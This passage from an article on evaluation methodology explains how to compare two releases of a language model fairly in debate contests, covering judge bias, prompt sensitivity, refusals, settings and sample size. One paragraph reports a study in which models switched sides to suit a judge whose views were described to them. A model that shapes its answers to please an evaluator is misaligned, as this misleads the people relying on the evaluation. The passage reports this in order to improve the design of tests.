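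A judge can also underrate itself. When Claude 2.1 judged the story debates, it put Claude 1.3 slightly ahead of itself, and Llama 3 gave itself a smaller lead over Llama 2 13B than GPT-4 gave it. Neither result is precise, but both show that a developer can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a standard amount.

The usual precaution is to exclude judges from the contestants' model families, as Zhao and colleagues did in Auto-Arena. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a judge from another maker can still resemble one release more than the other. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that a judge favours models that behave like it, whoever made them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores response style and post-training data as two ways to reduce self-preference, and both can change between releases. A new release could therefore win more debates because its style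 has moved closer to an outside judge's.

### Why a panel has fewer votes than members

Using several judges should reduce the effect of one model's odd preferences, but only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on items with known answers. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51 items (5.1%).

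The effective number of independent votes on a panel is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, n is 2.18. Enlarging the panel hardly helps. However many judges it had, n could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, as long as the correlation stayed the same. A panel of three would be worth about 1.7 votes.

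Debate judges' errors may be more or less correlated than these, since the task was different. But shared preferences are especially likely to matter when the debaters are closely matched. If most chatbots have learned to prefer orderly speeches with clear headings, a panel of them will consistently favour a release that writes this way, and their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is.

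High agreement among judges does not rule out a shared bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* argues that consensus among models is different from agreement with people. An organiser can reduce the risk of shared bias by choosing judges that tend to make different errors, even if some are slightly less accurate individually. Finding such judges requires debates with known answers or human verdicts.

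### How easily the judge changes its mind

Judges also differ in how easily any argument persuades them. In Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, two models labelled the same text, for instance as sarcastic or literal, and explained their choice. When they disagreed, one model (the listener) read the label and explanation from the other (the speaker) alongside its own and chose again. The researchers ran each step ten times and measured how much the listener's probability of choosing the speaker's label rose. On this measure, 0 means no influence and 1 means the listener always switched.

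The main comparison paired four models in every combination on three tasks. Average susceptibility varied more across listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than average persuasiveness did across speakers (0.10). The choice of listener therefore accounted for about 3.6 times as much variance as the choice of speaker.

When two debaters face the same judge, the judge's susceptibility doesn't favour either of them. But it matters when a developer compares persuasion scores from different judges. On the sarcasm task, average susceptibility was 0.89 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.28 for gpt-oss-20B. If a developer tested an old release on gpt-oss-20B and its successor on Gemma, the successor could appear three times as persuasive without being any better.

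Neither size nor consistency reliably indicated that a judge was hard to sway. Gemma gave the same label in all ten attempts on 99.95% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the most easily influenced judge. The smallest of the four models, gpt-oss-20B, was the least susceptible on that task. Getting the same verdict on every rerun therefore shows only that a judge's verdicts contain little random noise.

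The judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Laustsen and colleagues stopped showing the listener its own earlier answer, Llama 3.3 70B's influence on Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 0.13 to 0.76, while Qwen's influence on Llama stayed at 0.53. A debate judge that records its own opinion before the speeches may therefore be much harder to persuade than one that doesn't, and the size of the difference depends on the model.

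The speaker's arguments still affected the result. In another test, the researchers swapped the two sides' labels and explanations, so that each listener saw its own reasoning presented as the other model's. Llama became harder to influence (its score fell from 0.58 to 0.43), and gpt-oss-20B became easier to influence (its score rose from 0.11 to 0.39). Both gave more weight to gpt-oss-20B's reasoning, whichever model it was attributed to.

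Listeners moved further from the speaker's view in an average of 7 to 15% of cases, depending on the task, and much more often in some pairings than in others. Having debaters swap sides would not cancel out such a preference for or against a particular speaker. But the tests were single exchanges about short texts, with no opponent to answer the speaker, and they used compressed versions of the models. The results are better evidence that judges differ than that any one of them would judge debates poorly.

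### Improving the judge

Repeated voting can reduce a judge's random errors. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate three times and took the majority verdict, which removed 19% of its errors and raised its accuracy by four percentage points. More than three votes brought no further gain. Repetition can't correct a stable preference, which affects every vote. In consultancy, where only one side speaks, extra votes made the judge slightly less accurate.

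Showing GPT-4-Turbo four earlier debates with the correct verdicts raised its accuracy as a judge by about six percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained nothing from such examples, but it improved when the researchers trained it on 569 debates labelled with the right answers. Training it to imitate people's written reasoning made it worse. These methods need known answers, so for a motion with no known answer, an organiser would have to use human verdicts, and the judge would also learn those people's tastes.

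Rewriting the speeches to remove style may also remove part of what makes them persuasive, and it adds the rewriting model's own habits. In a related test, Labruna and colleagues had models compare paraphrases of the ChangeMyView replies, in random order and with several prompts. Accuracy was 51 to 54%, lower than when models read the original replies in random order.

That leaves checking the judge against people on the same debates. The developer would compare the new release's win rate under the model judge with its win rate under human judges. If the two disagree on a share d of n debates, and the true difference in win rates is small, the measured difference has a standard error of about

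√(d/n).

If d is 19%, as it was in the comparison between GPT-4 and the students, 200 debates would measure the judge's bias towards one release to within about 6 percentage points, or 42 rating points. That is enough to detect a strong bias towards the new release's style. Measuring the bias to within 17 rating points, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, would take about 1,270 debates with human verdicts.

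## Prompts, assigned sides and sampling settings

Even with an unbiased judge, a test can favour one release because the debaters' instructions suit it better. Suppose a developer adjusts a debate prompt until Claude Opus 4.7 argues well, then gives the same prompt to Opus 4.8. The older release has an advantage because the developer fitted the prompt to its habits, and swapping sides doesn't remove that advantage.

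### Why a shared prompt can favour the old release

Model makers warn customers about this problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI told developers not to treat GPT-5.5 as a drop-in replacement for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and to start again from the smallest prompt that works. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 similarly warns that instructions to check its own work, left over from prompts for earlier models, make Opus 5 check too much.

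Debate prompts often ask for concision, as Moniri and colleagues' prompt did. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-5.6* warns that such an instruction can make replies too brief, because GPT-5.6 is already more concise than GPT-5.5. A new release could therefore lose a debate by leaving out much of its case. The same guide reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of OpenAI's own coding tests.

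Makers publish few numbers behind this advice, but Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested the effect directly. They had successive versions of several models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and counted how often the grade matched a person's. One prompt asked for a grade directly, and the other had the model check the passage against a fixed list of questions. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, agreement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the first prompt but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the second, so a developer who tested only one prompt would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

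Grading passages is more like judging a debate than taking part in one, so the result applies most directly to organisers who replace their judge with a newer version of the same model. They should check the judge's prompt again before trusting the new judge's verdicts.

Reusing an old prompt doesn't always make a new model perform worse. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a prompt optimised for Claude 3 Haiku worked about as well on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite as prompts adapted to that model by hand or by software. Adapting prompts can also take a long time. The company Tursio reports in *Prompt Migration* (2025) that its first move to a new model took a couple of months, and a structured procedure later cut this to a couple of weeks.

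Giving each release its own prompt creates the opposite risk, because the developer may try harder with the new one. In *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a study of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, choosing the best prompt for one model and leaving the others on the default was enough to change the leaderboard. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), using the best-performing prompt changed the order of six models on five of seven benchmarks. Qwen3 4B gained a total of six places across the seven, while the leader, o3 Mini, lost two. A fair comparison therefore needs equal effort on both prompts, using practice motions that don't appear in the test.

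### How far rewording moves a comparison

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measures prompt sensitivity by how much each model's score varies across prompts and by how well the rankings under different prompts correlate. The second measure is of little use for comparing two versions of one model, because the correlation between two rankings of two models can only be 1 or −1.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, use a measure that works for two models, which they call the pairwise wording spread. If D(w) is one model's accuracy minus the other's under wording w,

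spread = largest D(w) − smallest D(w).

If a model leads by 8 percentage points under one wording and trails by 4 under another, the spread is 12 points. The researchers gave six open models questions about molecules in five wordings. The median spread was 17 points when the models could call a program that computed the answer, and 2 points when the program's report was already in the prompt. Models were almost always right when they called the program, but the wording affected how often several of them called it. Wording might also affect how often a debater quotes a source text, which would look like a difference in skill.

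*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single change to a prompt, such as a typo, extra punctuation or a paraphrase, altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. But a ranking changes whenever any two models trade places. If each of the five neighbouring pairs had an independent 18% chance of swapping, the ranking would change 63% of the time.

Two organisers' debate prompts are most likely to differ by paraphrase, and paraphrases usually lowered scores less than typos did. The worst paraphrase lowered scores across six benchmarks by an average of 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning. Rewording alone could therefore change the gap between those two models by about five points.

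Rewording the judge's instructions can change the ranking too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models under five wordings of the judge's prompt. On a test of factual correctness, the average rank correlation between wordings was 0.18. This means two wordings disagreed, on average, about the order of roughly 2.5 of the six pairs of models, compared with three expected by chance. Rankings were more stable for summaries and dialogue.

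*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found much better agreement. Six models were ranked using 12 judge prompts, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.89, meaning that two rankings differed, on average, on the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. The safest and least safe models kept their places, and most reversals were between models with similar scores. Successive versions of a model usually have similar scores, so a change of judge prompt is more likely to reverse a comparison between them than to alter a general ranking.

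Direct evidence from debates is scarcer. *DS@GT at Touché* (Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar, 2025) describes a competition entry that tested six models as debaters, using one prompt with a 60-word limit. GPT-4.1 scored 0.70 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.42. Two thirds of that gap came from one of the four criteria, whether a reply gave the right amount of information. GPT-4.1 met it in 95% of replies and GPT-4o in 20%. A prompt that specified what each reply should contain might have narrowed the gap considerably, but the team didn't test one.

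### Arguing for and against a model's own view

When debaters swap sides, each spends half of its debates defending a position it would not choose. Before their study of Claude Opus 4.5, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested how much this matters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025).

The researchers started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145. "Belief" here means only a stable answer, and the researchers call their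 method relatively weak.

Every pair of models debated all 145 questions. Each side gave three speeches of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own belief. When the debaters took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had nearly the same rating on the sides they believed, but o3 led by 102 points overall. Most of that gap came from debates in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to argue against its own answers.

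Part of the effect may come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same answer to a question about 85% of the time, regardless of who argued. Some of the questions were easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. If the judge shared the debaters' answers, a model arguing for its own belief usually also had the easier side.

This explanation also fits a second test, in which GPT-5-chat compared single arguments that a model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may take more elaborate arguments. Their results show that models won more often when defending their own views, but not that holding a view made them argue better.

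The researchers also described to each model a judge whose personality they had designed to clash with the model's belief, then let the model choose a side. The models frequently switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they weren't given the description. Organisers who let each release pick its side may therefore be comparing how well the releases guess the judge's opinion.

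### Taking turns or speaking at once

Carro and colleagues ran the debates with both alternating and simultaneous turns. The table shows each model's rating in each format.

| Model | Alternating turns | Simultaneous turns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 107.6 | 110.7 | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 12.9 | +6.9 |
| GPT-4o | −59.8 | −35.3 | +24.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −53.8 | −88.3 | −34.5 |

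GPT-4o trailed Gemini by 6 points when they took turns and led it by 53 when they spoke simultaneously. If the debates are independent, that 59-point swing has a standard error of about 20 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. But the two formats also assigned sides differently. In the alternating format, one model chose its side and the other took the remaining one, so the models did not always swap sides.

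When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. The second speaker had no general advantage in Moniri and colleagues' contest between Llama 2 and Llama 3, perhaps because it used a different judge and different topics.

If the debaters take turns, each motion needs four debates so that each release argues each side once as the first speaker and once as the second.

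### When two releases hold different views

Having two releases swap sides mostly cancels the effect of a difference in their opinions. If the old release supports a motion and the new one opposes it, both argue for their own view in one debate and against it in the other.

Swapping sides doesn't cancel a difference in how well two releases argue against their own views. Suppose the releases are equally good when they agree with their side, but arguing against its own view lowers the old release's rating by 40 points and the new one's by 120. On a motion that both support, the new release wins 56% of the time when it argues in favour and 33% when it argues against. Its 45% average makes it appear 38 points worse. The result is nearly the same on a motion they disagree on.

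Whether those 38 points count as a loss of ability depends on the purpose of the test. They matter to someone who wants a sparring partner for a debating club, but someone who wants honest advice may prefer the new release. The organiser can report the two kinds of debate separately by asking both releases for their views beforehand, several times and in more than one wording. Motions on which the releases give opposite views are especially useful. Each side can be argued by one release whose stated view supports it and one whose view doesn't, so the organiser can separate the effect of a model's opinion from how easy the side is to argue.

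### Refusals and blocked speeches

A release may also refuse to argue a side, or a safety filter may stop its speech. OpenAI's cybersecurity and biology filters can block a GPT-5.6 reply while the model is writing it, and the company says they sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic has an Opus model answer some requests about these subjects in place of a Fable model. In a debate about virus research, an Opus model could therefore have written some of the speeches credited to Claude Fable 5.2.

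Refusals are easy to miss. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Sonnet 5, a refusal arrives as a successful response with a special stop code, not as an error. A program that checks only for errors could pass an empty speech to the judge, and the judge would award the debate to the opponent.

Suppose a new release refuses in 10% of its debates and wins 55% of the rest. If refusals count as losses, it wins 49.5% overall, and its lead of 35 rating points disappears. Both figures are useful, because 55% measures how well the release argues when it doesn't refuse and 49.5% how often a user would get a winning speech.

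An organiser who leaves out a refused debate should also leave out the debate with the sides swapped. If one side of a motion wins 80% of the time between equally good models and the new release refuses to argue the weaker side, counting only its debate on the stronger side would give it an expected win rate of 80%, even if it were no better than its opponent.

### Settings that change with the release

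The same request can run two releases under different settings. A request that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but turns it on in Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 defaults to no reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, while GPT-5.6 defaults to medium effort. By default, GPT-5.6 can also reuse its reasoning from earlier turns, which could help in a long debate.

Turning reasoning on or off can change a model's debate rating as much as moving to a new version does. In the June 2026 snapshot of the LLM Debate Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rated 1618.4 with reasoning on and 1599.7 with it off, a difference of 18.7 points. GPT-5.4 was rated 1606.9 with reasoning on and 1551.4 with it off, a difference of 55.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differed by only 17.0 points.

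The reasoning setting also determines which OpenAI release looks better. GPT-5.5 scored 1578.2, which is 28.7 points below GPT-5.4 with reasoning and 26.8 points above GPT-5.4 without it, though either gap could be due to chance. An organiser who left GPT-5.4 on its default setting, without reasoning, could have reported an improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, whereas the benchmark's main entries show a decline.

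Researchers can't always match the models' settings. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 says developers can't turn off the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says the same of GPT-6 Astra. A setting with the same name may also produce different amounts of reasoning in two releases. The best available approach is to compare the releases at the same named level and again at their defaults, and to publish how much text each one generated.

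Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. At zero, it should always pick the most likely one. Sonnet 4.6 accepts a temperature setting, but Sonnet 5 rejects any value other than the default. The intermediary OpenRouter ignores the setting for Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so an organiser who uses the service won't see the rejection and may believe that both releases ran at zero when only Sonnet 4.6 did.

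Providers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the same length limit can allow one release more words than another. Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 does, so a limit that allowed Sonnet 4.6 150 words would allow Sonnet 5 about 115. The limit also includes any reasoning, so Sonnet 5 might run out of tokens before finishing its speech. Counting words after the model has finished avoids both problems, though releases can still use different amounts of the allowance. Under Miyaguchi and colleagues' 60-word limit, Claude Opus 4 averaged 56.5 words and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 44.4.

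### Variation between runs

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same text twice. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated some of their tests at temperature zero, up to 7% of answers changed in three tests and 49% in a fourth. The comparisons between models changed much less, by at most 3.6 percentage points on their measure of spread. Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini tests three times and found that overall agreement with people varied by less than 0.1 points.

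Debates probably vary more because each speech responds to the previous ones. If each speech had a 7% chance of changing, about half of ten-turn debates would contain at least one changed speech, and the speeches after it would respond to different arguments.

Even if researchers record a model's dated version, the systems around it can change. Anthropic updated its biology filter for Fable models on August 6, 2026, so a debate from July may not be comparable with one from September. Running the old and new releases on the same days, in random order, prevents such an update from affecting only one of them.

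### Why repeats can't replace topics

The score in a comparison is an average over topics, prompts and repeated runs. Suppose T topics each run under P prompts, with k repeats of every combination. The variance of the average is

σ²_topic/T + σ²_prompt/P + σ²_combination/(TP) + σ²_run/(TPk).

Here σ_topic is how much the new release's advantage varies from topic to topic, and σ_prompt is how much its average advantage varies with the wording. σ_combination is the variation from wordings that help only on particular topics, and σ_run is the variation between identical runs. Only the last term contains k, so repeats can't reduce the others.

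The assumed standard deviations are 20 percentage points for topics, 3 for prompts, 10 for combinations and 22 for runs. Together, they give about as much variation as a contest in which 60% of matchups end in a tie, as happened between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

| Topics | Prompts | Repeats | Total matchups | Standard error | In rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 7.0% | 48 |
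| 25 | 1 | 40 | 1,000 | 5.4% | 38 |
| 25 | 4 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.4% | 31 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.2% | 22 |
| 250 | 4 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.1% | 15 |

Running each of 25 topics forty times instead of once costs forty times as much and lowers the error by less than a quarter. Spending the same money on 1,000 different topics lowers it by more than half. With that many topics, most of the remaining error comes from using a single prompt, so running 250 topics under each of four prompts lowers the error further.

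Romanou and colleagues found that, on benchmark questions, changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most open models' results and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5's and GPT-5's. They ran each version of the prompt once, so these shares include some variation between runs.

### A comparison from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new release debates better than the old one, and would only care about a gap of at least 35 rating points (a 55% score). Before running any debates, the developer writes down the dated versions, the reasoning effort, the rules and the planned analysis.

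The test uses 600 new motions, 60 for each of ten prompt conditions. In five conditions, both releases get the same prompt, in a wording that nobody has tried on either. In each of the other five, a different person writes one prompt for the old release and one for the new, using the same number of practice debates for both. All the prompts assign a side and ask for plain paragraphs, because some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, tend to use lists and tables that a judge might reward.

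Both releases state their view on every motion before debating it twice, swapping sides, for 1,200 debates in all. In each debate, both write three speeches of up to 150 words, and they write simultaneously. A program cuts longer speeches at the last full sentence within the limit. The token limit is high enough that reasoning never uses up the space needed for the speech.

Three judge models from three other makers read each debate in both orders. The majority of their six verdicts decides the winner, and a 3–3 split counts as half a win for each side. People also judge 200 of the debates to check whether the models' verdicts favour one release.

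If a release refuses, the program repeats the request once. After a second refusal, the developer removes the whole matchup from the main result, reports how often each release refused, and recalculates the score, counting refusals as losses.

Three sets of self-matches, on 100 motions each, check the procedure. In the first, the old release debates an identical copy and should score between about 46% and 54%. In the second, the old release using its own prompts debates a copy using the shared prompts. The third set repeats this comparison with the new release. The last two sets show how much each release gained from its own prompts, to within about 6 percentage points.

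The size of the test follows from the assumed variation. With one matchup per motion, the variance of the overall score is

(0.20² + 0.10² + 0.22²)/600 + 0.03²/10 = 0.00025,

so the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The main analysis averages the 60 matchups in each condition and treats the ten averages as its data. Ten values give only a rough estimate of their own spread, so the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, or about 3.6 points. The test then has about an 80% chance of detecting a true score of 55%. Six conditions of 100 motions would lower that chance to about 60%, although the number of debates would be the same. A pilot on 50 other motions can show whether the assumed variation is realistic.

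The developer also decides in advance how to read the result. If the whole interval is above 50%, the new release debates better under these conditions, and if the whole interval is below 50%, it debates worse. If the interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%, any difference is too small to matter. Any other result is inconclusive.

Suppose the new release scores 51% with shared prompts and 58% with its own. Its overall score is 54.5%, with an interval from about 51% to 58%, so it is better by the rule. The 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too wide to show that the new release needs its own prompts. But if the copy using those prompts also clearly won the new release's self-matches, and the old release's self-matches showed no such advantage, the developer would have good reason to rewrite the prompts before switching.
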